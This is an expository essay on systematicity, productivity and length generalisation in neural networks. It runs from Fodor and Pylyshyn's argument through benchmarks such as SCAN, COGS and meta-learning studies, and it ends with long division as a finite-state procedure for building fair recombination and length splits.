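# Systematicity and productivity as tests of generalisation: extending arithmetic and sequence tasks to longer inputs

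## What do systematicity and productivity mean?

Systematicity and productivity are abilities that people show when they use language, and that machine learning researchers look for in neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples. Systematicity is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts if one can already handle related combinations. Productivity is the ability to handle an open-ended range of expressions using finite means. Both are forms of generalisation, which means getting cases right that the learner has never seen.

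Addition provides a simple test of both systematicity and productivity. Suppose a researcher trains a network to add two numbers of up to ten digits, written one above the other. To test systematicity, the researcher removes from the training set every sum with a 7 directly above an 8, but keeps sums with an 8 above a 7 and sums that pair either digit with other digits. The researcher then gives the trained network 47 + 38, a short problem in which only the pairing in the right-hand column is new. To test productivity, the researcher keeps every pairing in the training set and gives the trained network two 50-digit numbers to add. The columns look like those in the training sums, but there are far more of them.

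The numbers that go into a sum are its *operands*. A *recombination split* divides the examples by pairing, at lengths that training covers. A *length split* puts short examples in training and longer ones in the test, and a network that gets the longer ones right shows *length extrapolation*, which many papers call length generalisation. A network could pass either test and fail the other. The habit of treating them as a pair comes from a debate about the human mind, which also explains much of what people expect the tests to show.

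### Compositionality and the two abilities

Both abilities rest on the principle of *compositionality*, that the meanings of the parts of a complex expression and the way they combine determine the meaning of the whole. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) trace its history in *From Frege to ChatGPT*. The principle is often named after the logician Gottlob Frege, who never formulated it. His former student Rudolf Carnap did formulate it, but for artificial languages meant for science and mathematics, which he doubted were good models of German or English. Noam Chomsky's work on grammar in the 1950s and 1960s overcame this doubt. Chomsky took formal grammars to describe what speakers know, and Richard Montague and others soon did the same for meaning. Compositionality then became a hypothesis in psychology, that people understand sentences they have never heard because they can work out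 the meaning from words and rules they already know.

The standard example of systematicity, given in *Compositional Linguistic Generalization in Artificial Neural Networks* (Kim, 2021), is that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", even on first hearing. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) contrasts this with learning a language from an enormous phrase book. Someone who did that might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers know only the vocabulary of their language in this way, since learning the word "cat" doesn't help with "deciduous conifer". Systematicity is therefore a property of knowing a language's grammar, not its vocabulary.

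Most children learn the hundred sums of two single digits by heart, much like vocabulary. A network that was never trained on 7 and 8 together, in any order or column, may fail on 47 + 38 because it lacks that fact, and the failure would show little about how well it has learned the method. A fair recombination test therefore includes the fact somewhere in the training data, for instance as an 8 above a 7.

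The slogan for productivity, that language "makes infinite use of finite means", comes from the nineteenth-century scholar Wilhelm von Humboldt. Chomsky took it up in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). In a passage reproduced in Inquiry Into Inquiry's *Infinite Uses → Finite Means* (2013), Chomsky added that a real understanding of how a language could do this was only about thirty years old and had come from the foundations of mathematics. Language does it through recursion, in which a rule can apply to its own output. Inference's *On Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* gives the example of "the cat is on the mat", which can be extended to "John believes that the cat is on the mat" and then extended again in the same way, much as every whole number has a successor. Humboldt may not have meant all of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm von Humboldt* warns that later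 linguists, including Chomsky, took from Humboldt mainly what supported their own projects.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, which was winning many converts in the 1980s. Connectionists modelled the mind as a network of simple units that pass activity to one another along weighted connections. Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the older view, which they called Classical, that the mind works on symbols with internal structure, as a conventional computer does.

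1. Thought is systematic. Nobody can think that John loves the girl and yet be unable to think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn were ready to bet that the same holds for animals, so that no creature could learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle and be incapable of learning the reverse.
2. Shared structure explains this. If the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and each part contributes about the same meaning to both, then whoever can form one can form the other.
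3. Connectionist networks have no such structure. A researcher may label one node "A&B" and another "A", but the node for "A&B" does not contain the node for "A". Activity merely passes between them, and it would pass in the same way under any other labels.
4. Nothing in a network's design therefore prevents it from representing that John loves the girl while having no means of representing the reverse. Gaps of this kind ought to be common in networks, and minds do not have them.
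5. So the mind, at the level at which it represents the world, is not a connectionist network.

A connectionist could answer by building only networks that can represent both thoughts or neither. Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated this and replied that a theory must explain what enforces systematicity, and that the only mechanism known to do so was a system of structured symbols. They accepted that a network might implement such a system, as transistors implement a word processor, but then the explanation would lie in the symbols, and the network would be a theory of the hardware. *Systematicity redux* presents the result as a dilemma. Connectionism fails as a theory of how the mind is organised if it cannot explain systematicity, and it offers no alternative to a symbolic system if it explains systematicity by implementing one.

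### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, objected that the argument proves too much. It makes no exception for networks built to implement a symbolic system, so if it is sound, those networks cannot handle compositional meaning either. Yet everyone in the dispute, including Fodor and Pylyshyn, accepted that a network can implement a Turing machine (at least one with a long but finite tape) and that a Turing machine can handle compositional meaning. The argument therefore contains a mistake somewhere.

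Chalmers argued that Fodor and Pylyshyn went wrong in generalising from one sort of network to all of them. They reasoned about a network with one node per concept and then said that nothing would change if each concept were a pattern spread over many nodes. They are right about networks with one fixed node per concept, where "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" activate the same nodes and so cannot be distinguished. But a spread-out pattern can vary with the concept's role, so that John as lover and John as loved are represented differently. The argument can also be read as applying to every system whose representations do not literally contain the representations of their parts, which exempts systems whose representations do. Chalmers objects that this reading also assumes the point at issue, that only literal containment will do.

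Chalmers supported this with an experiment. One network learned to compress each of 250 short sentences, half active ("John loves Michael") and half passive ("Michael is loved by John"), into a pattern over 13 units. A second network learned to turn the pattern for an active sentence into the pattern for its passive without first decoding it into words. It trained on 75 pairs. On the 50 active sentences held back, every output decoded to the correct passive, and the reverse transformation did equally well.

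This is effectively a recombination split, and the result is clean, but the compressing network had already seen all 250 sentences, so only the transformation was tested on anything new. Chalmers also granted that people do not need to meet more than half of the possible sentences before they can form a passive. Every sentence had the same shape, so the experiment did not test whether the network could apply anything it had learned about structure to a longer sentence.

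On the classical side, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin also argued in 1990 that connectionists had to show why minds *must* be systematic, and that presenting one network that happens to be systematic did not address this. Chalmers replied that a brain with different wiring might not be systematic either. A theory needs to explain why networks of a certain kind become systematic under any reasonable conditions of development, and Chalmers conceded that connectionists did not yet have such an explanation. A year later, *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) listed half a dozen models proposed as answers to the challenge and judged it generally unclear whether they met it.

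Chalmers's logical point seems to me hard to resist as a reply to a claim of impossibility.

 

Systematicity still needs an explanation. That explanation depends on which networks become systematic and after what training, which researchers have to find out by experiment because they can't tell from a diagram of nodes.

### Why they leaned on systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn began with an argument from productivity. They argued that the mind must build its representations out of parts because it can represent indefinitely many things with finite means. But this argument relies on an idealisation, since no one has ever produced or understood more than a finite number of sentences. The ability is unbounded only if we consider what a speaker could do with unlimited memory, attention and time.

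Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the idealisation was justified. People do better with difficult sentences when they have more time or a pencil and paper, which suggests that they are limited by resources rather than knowledge. They compared this with addition, where a person's knowledge covers an unbounded number of sums. A Turing machine illustrates the distinction, since one can give it more tape without changing its program. Adding units to a network, however, changes the connections and therefore the machine itself, so they concluded that networks could not be productive.

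The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland denied that unbounded capacities were essential to human thought. They pointed to sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which most readers cannot follow even though it has only two embeddings. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that other recursive sentences are easy, such as the one about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat. Still, they preferred not to rest their case on a premise that connectionists could reject. Systematicity led them to the same conclusion without assuming unbounded capacities, because it requires only that people who understand one short sentence also understand its rearrangement.

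Some linguists doubt that languages have infinitely many sentences. The usual argument for infinity is that any sentence can be extended by another clause, so there is no longest sentence. This assumes that the rule holds at every length, but nobody has tested speakers' judgements of sentences a million words long. Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz argued in 2010 that the evidence does not settle the matter. According to Nefdt (2024), in *Pullum's philosophy of linguistics*, they held that the constraints of a grammar are compatible with infinitely many sentences, a huge finite number or only a few. Pullum, in *Theorizing About the Syntax of Human Language*, calls the controversy overblown and attributes it to the formalism. A grammar that generates sentences must generate either a definite finite number or infinitely many, while a grammar that consists of statements about how sentences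 are built can leave the number open.

*Recursion, Infinity, and Modeling* (2010) also argues that linguists reason in a circle, explaining the infinity of language by recursion and then justifying recursion by the infinity of language. It treats infinity as a modelling choice. For some languages, a finite description looks natural. *Resolving the Infinitude Controversy* lists Dyirbal in Australia and Hixkaryána in the Amazon among them, but notes that the infinite view has more adherents in syntax.

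None of this affects arithmetic, because there is no largest whole number and every pair of whole numbers has a sum, whether or not anyone works it out. The domain of addition is therefore infinite, and the remaining question is how far a given learner's ability extends into it.

### The networks under test

Most of these learners are now *transformers*, the dominant design for language models. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains how they work. The model handles text as a sequence of *tokens*, drawn from a fixed vocabulary of words and pieces of words. A number may enter as one token, as several chunks or digit by digit. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and updates it layer by layer through *attention*, which computes a weighted mixture of information from other tokens, giving more weight to the more relevant ones. From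 the result, the model predicts the next token, appends it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the model's internal weights on many examples so that its predictions improve.

Attention by itself compares tokens by their content, which makes arithmetic difficult because numbers such as 47 and 74 differ only in the order of their digits. Most transformers therefore also receive a *positional encoding*, which marks each token's place in the sequence. Many can also use a *scratchpad*, or chain of thought, in which they write out intermediate steps, such as the carry from each column, before giving the answer.

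A transformer applies the same weights to every token, so a longer input or scratchpad gives it more working space without changing its program, at least up to the longest sequence it can accept. Fodor and Pylyshyn denied that networks could be productive because adding memory to a network would change its program, and that objection does not apply to transformers. Having more space does not guarantee that training will produce a program that uses it well.

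The *training distribution* is the range of examples a model learns from and how often each kind occurs. The *test distribution* is the equivalent for the test examples. The two match in an ordinary test, but recombination and length splits make them differ on purpose. Millière and Buckner describe a common sceptical view that language models succeed at interpolation, in regions that the training examples cover well, and fail at extrapolation, where there is little or no coverage. Whether a test involves interpolation or extrapolation depends on how similarity is defined. For example, 47 + 38 is in the middle of the training data if sums are compared by length, but outside it if they are compared by which numbers are paired.

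### From an unbounded ability to a finite test

The principle of compositionality does not itself supply a test. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019), which builds a suite of five tests around the principle, points out that the principle alone excludes almost nothing. It holds trivially if every sentence is treated as a single part with its own meaning. It also describes languages, and does not specify what a speaker or a model would have to do to count as compositional.

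The philosopher Gareth Evans suggested a way to bridge this gap, which Russin and colleagues retell. A language with ten names and ten predicates has a hundred possible sentences. Suppose one speaker knows the twenty words and how to join them, while another has learned each sentence separately. Both behave identically on those hundred sentences, but we can tell them apart by teaching each a new sentence, *Fz*, with an unfamiliar name, *z*, and checking whether they also understand *Gz* and *Hz*. Recombination splits use the same approach. The cognitive scientist Robert Hadley later graded systematicity by how new the combinations are.

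Memorisation can hardly explain success on long numbers. There are about 81 quintillion ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, so a model that reliably adds ten-digit pairs it hasn't seen before must have some method. A length split can show whether that method depends on the numbers having ten digits. Fodor and Pylyshyn made a similar methodological case for idealising an ability as unbounded, since doing so forces the theorist to separate the method from the resources available for carrying it out.

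A pass at 50 digits is good evidence that a method works on inputs much longer than those in training. It cannot establish that the method works at every length, because a method that fails at 60 digits would also pass, and any longer test has the same limitation. Nobody has watched a person add numbers of every length either. We say that someone knows how to add because that is the best explanation of what they do, including how they work through a sum and correct their mistakes.

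Failures are harder to interpret than they seem, partly because of how researchers score answers. Under *exact match*, an answer counts as correct only if every symbol is right. Suppose a model gets each digit right 99 times in 100, independently of the others. It will then get about 90% of 11-digit answers wholly right but only about 60% of 51-digit answers, even though its accuracy on each digit is the same. More generally, Millière and Buckner distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what the system does on a given occasion, and point out that poor performance may come from factors unrelated to the ability being tested. Fodor and Pylyshyn's pencil and paper example suggests a check. If a model fails at 50 digits but succeeds once it can write out its carries, the failure was plausibly due to a lack of working space. If it still fails, its method may be wrong, or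 it may be losing its place over so many steps.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's theory predicts that a mind capable of one inference will be capable of others with the same logical form, but a footnote exempts inferences that differ in complexity, for example because their premises are longer. They wrote that a mind that could manage the short version and not the long one would be neither very surprising nor very interesting. They would be troubled by a mind that could handle premises with one, three or five parts but not those with two, four or six. By the same reasoning, a gradual decline in a model's ability to add numbers beyond ten digits is not evidence against systematicity. A model that could add 12-digit and 14-digit numbers but not 13-digit ones would have the kind of gap they thought no mind could have.

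## How have benchmarks tested longer inputs and new combinations, and do the results agree?

Since 2018, researchers have tested networks for systematicity and productivity mostly on small artificial languages. They generate every example themselves, so they know which combinations and lengths appeared in training. The results don't agree on which ability is harder to learn. Networks failed on longer or deeper problems in some studies and on new combinations in others, and some networks passed one kind of test while failing the other. Much of the disagreement arises because hardly any of the tests changed only the length or only the combination.

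### SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 simple commands paired with the actions that carry them out. "Jump around right" means turning right and then jumping, four times. "Jump opposite left and walk thrice" means two left turns, one jump and three walks. The network reads a command and must output the whole action sequence without a mistake.

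The networks were recurrent, so they read one token at a time and carried a running summary forward. This was the standard design for such tasks before transformers. Lake and Baroni tried 180 variants. When they split the commands at random, with 80% for training, the best variant got 99.8% of the remaining commands right. A network trained on only 4% of the commands still got about 93%. The networks could handle new commands as long as these resembled the training commands.

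In the length split, networks were trained on every command that takes up to 22 actions and tested on the rest, which take 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8% of the test commands right. The network that Lake and Baroni examined in detail succeeded almost only on the shortest test sequences, and its accuracy dropped sharply between 25 and 26 actions. This split tests longer outputs rather than longer inputs, since no SCAN command has more than nine words.

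The recombination split used the word "jump". In training, the network saw "jump" only by itself, but it saw "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of command. It then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice", and the best network got 1.2% right. When Lake and Baroni repeated the test with "turn left" in place of "jump", the best network got 90.3%. Unlike the jump, the left turn also occurs in the action sequences for "walk left" and many other training commands, so the network had seen how it combines with other actions. Accuracy on "jump" rose gradually as composed "jump" commands were added to the training set, reaching 38.3% with eight and 88.4% with 32, whereas a person who understood the rule for "twice" would presumably need fewer examples.

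By these scores, new combinations were harder than longer sequences, but the length split also contained new combinations. For example, its test set included "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice", although no training command had joined an "around … twice" phrase to an "opposite … thrice" phrase. Long action sequences in SCAN come from particular combinations of words, so excluding the long sequences from training also excludes those combinations.

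In a typical run of the "turn left" test, the network made 45 errors, all on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. It could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". Although the network scored 90%, it had the kind of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought no mind could have. Later networks scored higher, but it remained unclear what the scores meant. Hupkes and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring tokens through a sliding window, did better on SCAN but still made unsystematic errors.

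### PCFG SET

Hupkes and colleagues applied their five tests to PCFG SET, a task that involves editing strings of letters. (A PCFG, or probabilistic context-free grammar, is a set of rules for generating nested expressions at random.) Each input names one or more functions and the strings to apply them to. For example, "reverse A B C" gives "C B A", and "repeat reverse A B C" gives "C B A C B A". Because functions can be nested, inputs have no maximum length, unlike in SCAN.

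The systematicity split keeps certain pairs of functions out of training. For example, the training data might include "repeat" and "reverse" many times, each next to other functions, but never "repeat" applied directly to "reverse". The productivity split trains on inputs with up to eight functions and tests on inputs with nine or more.

The suite compared a recurrent network, a convolutional network and a transformer. The transformer got about 72% on new pairs and 50% on longer inputs. The convolutional network got 56% and 31%, and the recurrent network 53% and 30%. All three scored lower on the longer inputs, the reverse of the SCAN result. The transformer scored highest on both tests, which suggests that some of what helps with one also helps with the other.

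Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, offer a way to reconcile the two benchmarks. They use the three grades of systematicity that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994:

- A *weakly* systematic learner handles new combinations of words if each word has already occurred in the same grammatical position.
- A *quasi-systematic* learner can also do this inside embedded clauses, if it has seen simple sentences with the same structure.
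- A *strongly* systematic learner handles words in positions where it has never seen them.

The pairs test in PCFG SET seems to require only weak systematicity, because most functions will have appeared in most positions during training. The test with nine or more functions requires at least quasi-systematicity. In SCAN, the length split requires at least quasi-systematicity, and the "jump" split is meant to require strong systematicity, though without recursion. In both benchmarks, the harder test required the higher grade of systematicity, whether or not it tested length. Vegner and colleagues also conjecture that a weakly systematic learner can't be productive at all, since a sentence of a new length must have at least one word in a new position.

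### Stopping and other training choices

A network that writes out its answer must also produce an end marker when the answer is complete. In the training data for SCAN's length split, the end marker always came after 22 actions or fewer, so a network might learn to stop at about that point regardless of the command. Lake and Baroni checked this by preventing the networks from stopping too early. Accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2% for their best network on this task, but only from 13.8% to 23.6% for the network that had done best overall. Even with this help, the better network's accuracy fell from 96% on commands that need 24 actions to 23% on those that need 48. Early stopping therefore accounted for a large share of its errors, but not all of them.

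In 2020, Benjamin Newman and colleagues trained some networks with the end marker and others without it, then gave both kinds the correct length at test time. The networks trained without the marker did better on a bracket-closing task, where they extrapolated well to ten times the training length, and considerably better on SCAN's length split. Since both kinds of network stopped in the right place, the marker must have done some other harm during training. Newman and colleagues found that networks trained with it encoded their position in the sequence even when the task didn't require it, and this information was misleading at new lengths.

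Other basic choices mattered as much. In 2021, Róbert Csordás, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber retrained ordinary transformers on several of these benchmarks, changing how the networks scaled their input vectors and how long they trained. They also used relative positional encodings, which give the distance between two tokens rather than each token's absolute position. Accuracy on the productivity split of PCFG SET rose from 50% to 85%. The improvements hardly showed on ordinary test data, so a researcher who tuned a network on that data would have missed them. Several early failures that people had attributed to the transformer's design were therefore partly due to how the networks were trained.

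The same paper reported 100% accuracy on a SCAN length split, but with training sequences of up to 26 actions instead of the original 22. This small change matters because "jump around left thrice" takes 24 actions, as does the same command with "walk", "run" or "look". The original split therefore kept all of these commands out of training, while the later one allowed them. Some of the apparent failure to extrapolate on the original split was due to this combination missing from training.

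### Studies that ran both tests

Compositional Table Lookup (CTL) tests little besides the chaining of steps. It has eight symbols and a set of functions, each an arbitrary table that gives one output symbol for each input symbol. The expression "d a b 3" means look up 3 in table b, look up the result in table a, and look up that result in table d. Researchers usually train a network on short chains and test it on longer ones. Standard transformers fail this length split. It is solved perfectly by a recurrent network that reads the input in both directions and by the Neural Data Router, a transformer that Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber modified for such tasks.

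In *CTL++*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2022) then built a recombination split for the same task by dividing the functions into two groups. In one version, the training chains always alternate between the groups and the test chains stay within one group. The other version reverses this. Guessing would give about 12.5% accuracy.

| Network | Longer chains (CTL) | Trained on alternating groups, tested within one | Trained within one group, tested on alternating |
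|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, both directions | solved | 95% | 100% |
| Neural Data Router | solved | 34% | 75% |
| Standard transformer | failed | 21% | 75% |

Success on longer inputs came with success on new combinations for the recurrent network but not for the Neural Data Router. The Neural Data Router's 75% is an average over 25 training runs that differed only in their random starting points. Results varied widely across these runs, and eight passed 95%.

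Csordás and colleagues examined a failed run to find out why. The network had learned two internal patterns for the symbol 6, one for each group of functions. Functions in the first group had only received 6 in the first pattern during training, so they could not use a 6 that came from the second group. A long chain of functions would not expose this problem if every adjacent pair had appeared together in training, so a network can carry out many steps reliably and still fail on a new pair.

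Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2023), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Capture Compositionality in Arithmetic Reasoning?*, compared the two abilities using arithmetic problems written as short lists of assignments. They tested three sizes of T5, a transformer pretrained on a large amount of text. For systematicity, they trained T5 on single calculations ("A=1+2, A=?") and on picking out a value ("A=1, B=2, B=?"), then tested it on problems that need both ("A=1+2, B=2+3, B=?"). Accuracy was between 35% and 52%, depending on the model's size. For productivity, they trained it on problems with two calculations and tested it on problems with three, and accuracy was 100% at every size.

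Kudo and colleagues concluded that systematicity was harder than productivity. But the perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the longer problem needs no more calculation than the shorter one. To find C in "A=1+2, B=2+3, C=3+4, C=?", one only has to work out the last assignment. In another test the steps did depend on one another, as in "X=1+2, Y=X+3, Z=Y+4, Z=?", and accuracy fell to between 57% and 62% when problems went from two steps to three. New combinations were still harder in these linked problems. Models that had learned the separate operations got only 23% to 28% when they had to link two of them.

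A further experiment replaced arithmetic with operations on strings, such as joining 12 and 34 to make 1234, which a model can do by copying from the input. On one of the systematicity tests, the largest model's score rose from 36% to 87%. Much of the difficulty therefore came from producing and using numbers that don't appear in the problem. Another experiment trained the models to write out their intermediate steps. This made little difference to the largest model, which scored 34%, though every step had to be right as well as the answer. The systematicity problems were also longer than any of the training problems they combined, so this test too changed length and combination together.

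Visual questions gave the opposite result. *On the Generalization Capacity of Neural Networks During Generic Multimodal Reasoning* (Ito, Dan and colleagues, 2024) tested six network designs, including recurrent networks and several kinds of transformer, all trained from scratch on a task called gCOG. In this task, a network receives a grid of coloured letters and an instruction, such as to say whether there is an orange "t". In the simplest recombination test, the network had to apply a familiar operation to an object it had seen only with other operations in training. All six designs scored above 78%, and the best two above 97%, where chance was about 33%.

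Instructions can also contain conditions, such as "if there is a pink 't', give the location of the blue 'z'; otherwise, give the shape of the green object". On instructions of this size, the best network scored 66% on new combinations and only 75% on familiar ones, so most of its errors were not due to novelty. The productivity test used instructions with more conditions than any in training, and every network scored at or below chance. Adding layers improved the scores on new combinations but not the productivity score, and relative positional encodings didn't help either.

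The networks in gCOG choose one answer from a fixed list and never have to end a sequence, so this failure can't come from stopping at the wrong point. Ito and colleagues suggest that a new combination only requires a network to swap tokens within a familiar structure, while a deeper instruction requires it to build a new one. That seems to describe their test accurately, but the test may be unfair, because the training instructions contained at most one condition and so gave no example of how a second fits inside the first.

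### Nesting depth and missing evidence

Depth and length are easy to confuse because a sentence with more nested clauses is also longer. The confusion affected COGS, a benchmark that Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen introduced in 2020, in which a network turns English sentences into logical formulas. The formula for "The lion smiled" must record that there is a lion, that something smiles, and that the lion is the one smiling. Some tests put a familiar word into a new role, and others require a new structure, such as clauses nested more deeply than in training. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025), in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, summarise typical scores as about 90% on the word tests and close to zero on the structural ones.

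In 2023, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published a revised version, ReCOGS, which keeps the meanings of the formulas but changes how they are written. They joined short training examples into long ones, so that training covered long sequences but not deeply nested ones. They also removed redundant symbols from the formulas and broke an accidental link between a word's position in the sentence and its number in the formula. Vegner and colleagues report that the same networks then did much better on the structural tests. Since the required meanings had not changed, the earlier scores must have depended partly on notation. A very large gap remained between the word tests and the structural tests.

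Jabbar and colleagues tried to explain that gap by comparing an easy test with a hard one. In the easy test, the training data includes a name such as Paula only in isolation, with its logical form, and the network then has to interpret sentences about Paula. A small transformer scored 98% on COGS and 92% on ReCOGS. In the hard test, the training data includes phrases like "on the plate" only as modifiers of objects ("Noah ate the cake on the plate"), and the network then has to interpret sentences where they modify subjects ("The cake on the table burned"). The same transformer scored 0% on COGS and 1% on ReCOGS.

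They attribute this to the training data, which supports the right answer in the easy test but not in the hard one. Paula's logical form has the same shape as those of all the other names, and the other names appear everywhere in sentences, so a network can infer that Paula can too. Nothing in the data indicates that "on the plate" can follow a subject, so a learner could just as reasonably conclude that it can't. English does have such restrictions. For example, we say "the cat is asleep" but not "the asleep cat".

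They tested this by removing training evidence that helped with the easy test and adding evidence for the hard one. When they gave Paula a logical form shaped like a verb's, accuracy on sentences with Paula as the subject fell from 92% to 3%. When they left Paula's form alone but removed all names from subject position in training, it fell to 22%. For the hard test, they added training sentences in which phrases with "beside" modify subjects, while still keeping "in" and "on" out of that position. Accuracy rose from 4% to 87%. The network could already generalise from one preposition to the others, but it needed training examples in which such phrases modify subjects.

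One objection is that people might generalise without such evidence. In 2024, Kim and Paul Smolensky taught adults an invented language in which adjectives modified only objects, then had them describe scenes that called for a modified subject. The adults put the adjective on the subject more often than expected by chance. Jabbar and colleagues reply that the adults had a lifetime of experience with language, while the networks started with none. Their own results fit this reply, since a T5 model with ordinary pretraining scored 76% on the hard test in ReCOGS, where a transformer trained from scratch had scored zero. They argue that the test is still fair as long as pretraining doesn't include turning sentences into formulas.

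Training data never determines how a learner should extend a pattern to new cases, yet people extend patterns in roughly the same way as each other. Not every structural test should therefore be dismissed as unfair. But the unfairness argument limits what a score of zero can show. The failure on gCOG, for example, would be more informative if the training set had included some instructions with one condition nested inside another and the test had used deeper nesting.

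### Meta-learning for compositionality

Lake and Baroni returned to the subject in *Nature* in 2023 with a different training method, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC). *Meta-learning* means training a network on many small tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. In MLC, each task has its own invented grammar, in which some nonsense words stand for colours and others for functions, such as repeating three times whatever came before. The network receives 14 worked examples and has to interpret new strings by the same grammar, without any change to its weights. It did about as well as people on such tasks and made similar mistakes, which Lake and Baroni presented as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

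Lake and Baroni limited their claim to systematicity, setting productivity aside, and reported that their method did not overcome SCAN's length split. One criticism that Millière and Buckner list is that the network can't handle more repetitions than its training examples contained. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) objected that the set-up can barely test this, because it accepts at most ten input words and produces at most eight colours. They did find errors with repetition at short lengths. In one task, a word for "twice" appeared in only one example, alongside a word for "thrice". The network regularly treated "twice" as "thrice" and scored 41% on the task overall.

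Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, tested length directly. They retrained the transformer, which got 95.2% on the standard test, and gave it problems with answers of more than eight colours. Even when its first eight colours were correct, it stopped there with a probability of at least 98%, the same stopping problem as in SCAN. Accuracy also fell on longer inputs with short answers, from 64.5% at eight words to 16.3% at nine and below 1% from ten onwards. These results don't contradict Lake and Baroni, who had said that the method should work only on tasks like those in training.

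A second experiment is more damaging because it stays within the trained lengths. It used two functions, *f*, which reverses the order of its arguments, and *g*, which preserves it. The examples included the functions separately and in both mixed orders. The transformer could apply *f* three times in a row without error. When the two parts of the mixed sequence *f*, *g*, *f* came as separate questions, it got both right in 98.8% of cases. When given the whole sequence at once, it got none right, and most of its answers were the ones that *f*, *f*, *f* would have given. The two sequences have the same length, so length can't explain the failure. Few of the other experiments separate length from combination as cleanly.

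The high score on the standard test is compatible with this failure, because that test contained few new structures. Its symbols were new, but 178 of its 200 grammars used a set of three rule types that had already occurred together in training. Accuracy also fell with length inside the trained range, from 98.4% on inputs of two words to 64.5% on inputs of eight.

How much this matters depends on what MLC was for. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) argues that Lake and Baroni never say how their training would guarantee systematic behaviour, or explain it where it appears, and that this was the original demand. Russin and colleagues suggest, more favourably to MLC, that people too may be able to recombine freely only in domains for which evolution or earlier learning has prepared them. A network that fails outside its training could then still be a good model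 of a person. The experiment with *f* and *g* would bear on this if people found the mixed sequence easy, but Willkomm and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how people do on problems of that kind.

### Large language models

These tests are all hard to run properly on a large language model. They depend on keeping certain examples out of training, and researchers outside the company that built a model rarely know what it was trained on. Vegner and colleagues conclude that claims of strong systematicity may have to be limited to networks that researchers train themselves. The benchmarks are also public, and SCAN's commands and their solutions have been online since 2018.

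Large models can nevertheless score very well on the old splits. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues used 14 worked examples to prompt a version of GPT-3 to break each SCAN command into shorter ones and solve these in order, using each answer in the next step. The model scored at least 99% on every split, including the length split. With an ordinary chain of thought, it scored only 16%. Prior exposure to SCAN can't easily explain the difference, because it would have helped both methods. More likely, the model could already carry out the short commands and needed a reliable way to combine the results.

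After that result, SCAN can no longer be cited as a task language models cannot do, but the result doesn't show that they learned the commands' grammar from short examples alone, which the length split was designed to test. Arithmetic partly avoids this difficulty, because nearly all possible long sums are absent from any training text.

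## What must a model do differently when the numbers get longer?

Sometimes a longer problem only requires more repetitions of a step the model can already do. In other cases the step itself gets harder, or the model needs digits from further along the number before it can output anything. Which of these happens depends on the operation, which operand grows and how the problem is laid out.

### Long division

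To divide 3024 by 6 on paper, a person works through the digits of 3024 from left to right and keeps track of a remainder that starts at 0.

| Remainder so far | Next digit | Number to divide by 6 | Quotient digit | New remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 30 | 5 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 24 | 4 | 0 |

The quotient is 0504, or 504. With remainder *r*, next digit *d* and divisor *b*, every row follows the same rule:

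- quotient digit = ⌊(10*r* + *d*) / *b*⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down
- new remainder = (10*r* + *d*) mod *b*, which is what the division leaves over

When *b* is 6, the remainder is always between 0 and 5 and the digit between 0 and 9, so there are only 60 possible pairs. This procedure is a finite transducer, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads a symbol, writes a symbol and moves to its next state. In *Finite transducers for divisibility monoids*, the machine's output is the quotient and its final state is the remainder. *Synchronizable functions on integers* (2022) constructs division by *d* as a machine with *d* states, so six states are enough to divide a number of any length by 6.

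The dividends from 00 to 59 use each of the 60 pairs exactly once as their second step, so a model that has learned these two-digit problems has already met every individual step that a 50-digit dividend requires.

Both kinds of test can be built from this one task. For a recombination split, a researcher removes every dividend in which a remainder of 3 is followed by the digit 0, but keeps remainders of 3 before other digits and zeros after other remainders. The test problems then include 30 ÷ 6 and 3024 ÷ 6. For the test to be fair, the training data should include the missing fact in another form, such as 6 × 5 = 30. For a length split, the researcher keeps all 60 pairs, trains on dividends of up to five digits and tests on dividends of 50 digits. The recombination test should use short dividends. A random 60-digit dividend contains any given pair about once, so a long test after removing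 a pair would change length and combination together, as many of the older benchmarks did.

A longer divisor increases the number of cases a model must handle. Dividing by 256 can leave 256 different remainders, which makes 2,560 pairs of remainder and digit. A model that handles many divisors needs the right response to every combination of divisor, remainder and digit. There are 440 such combinations for the divisors 2 to 9, 49,050 for the two-digit divisors and nearly five million for the three-digit ones.

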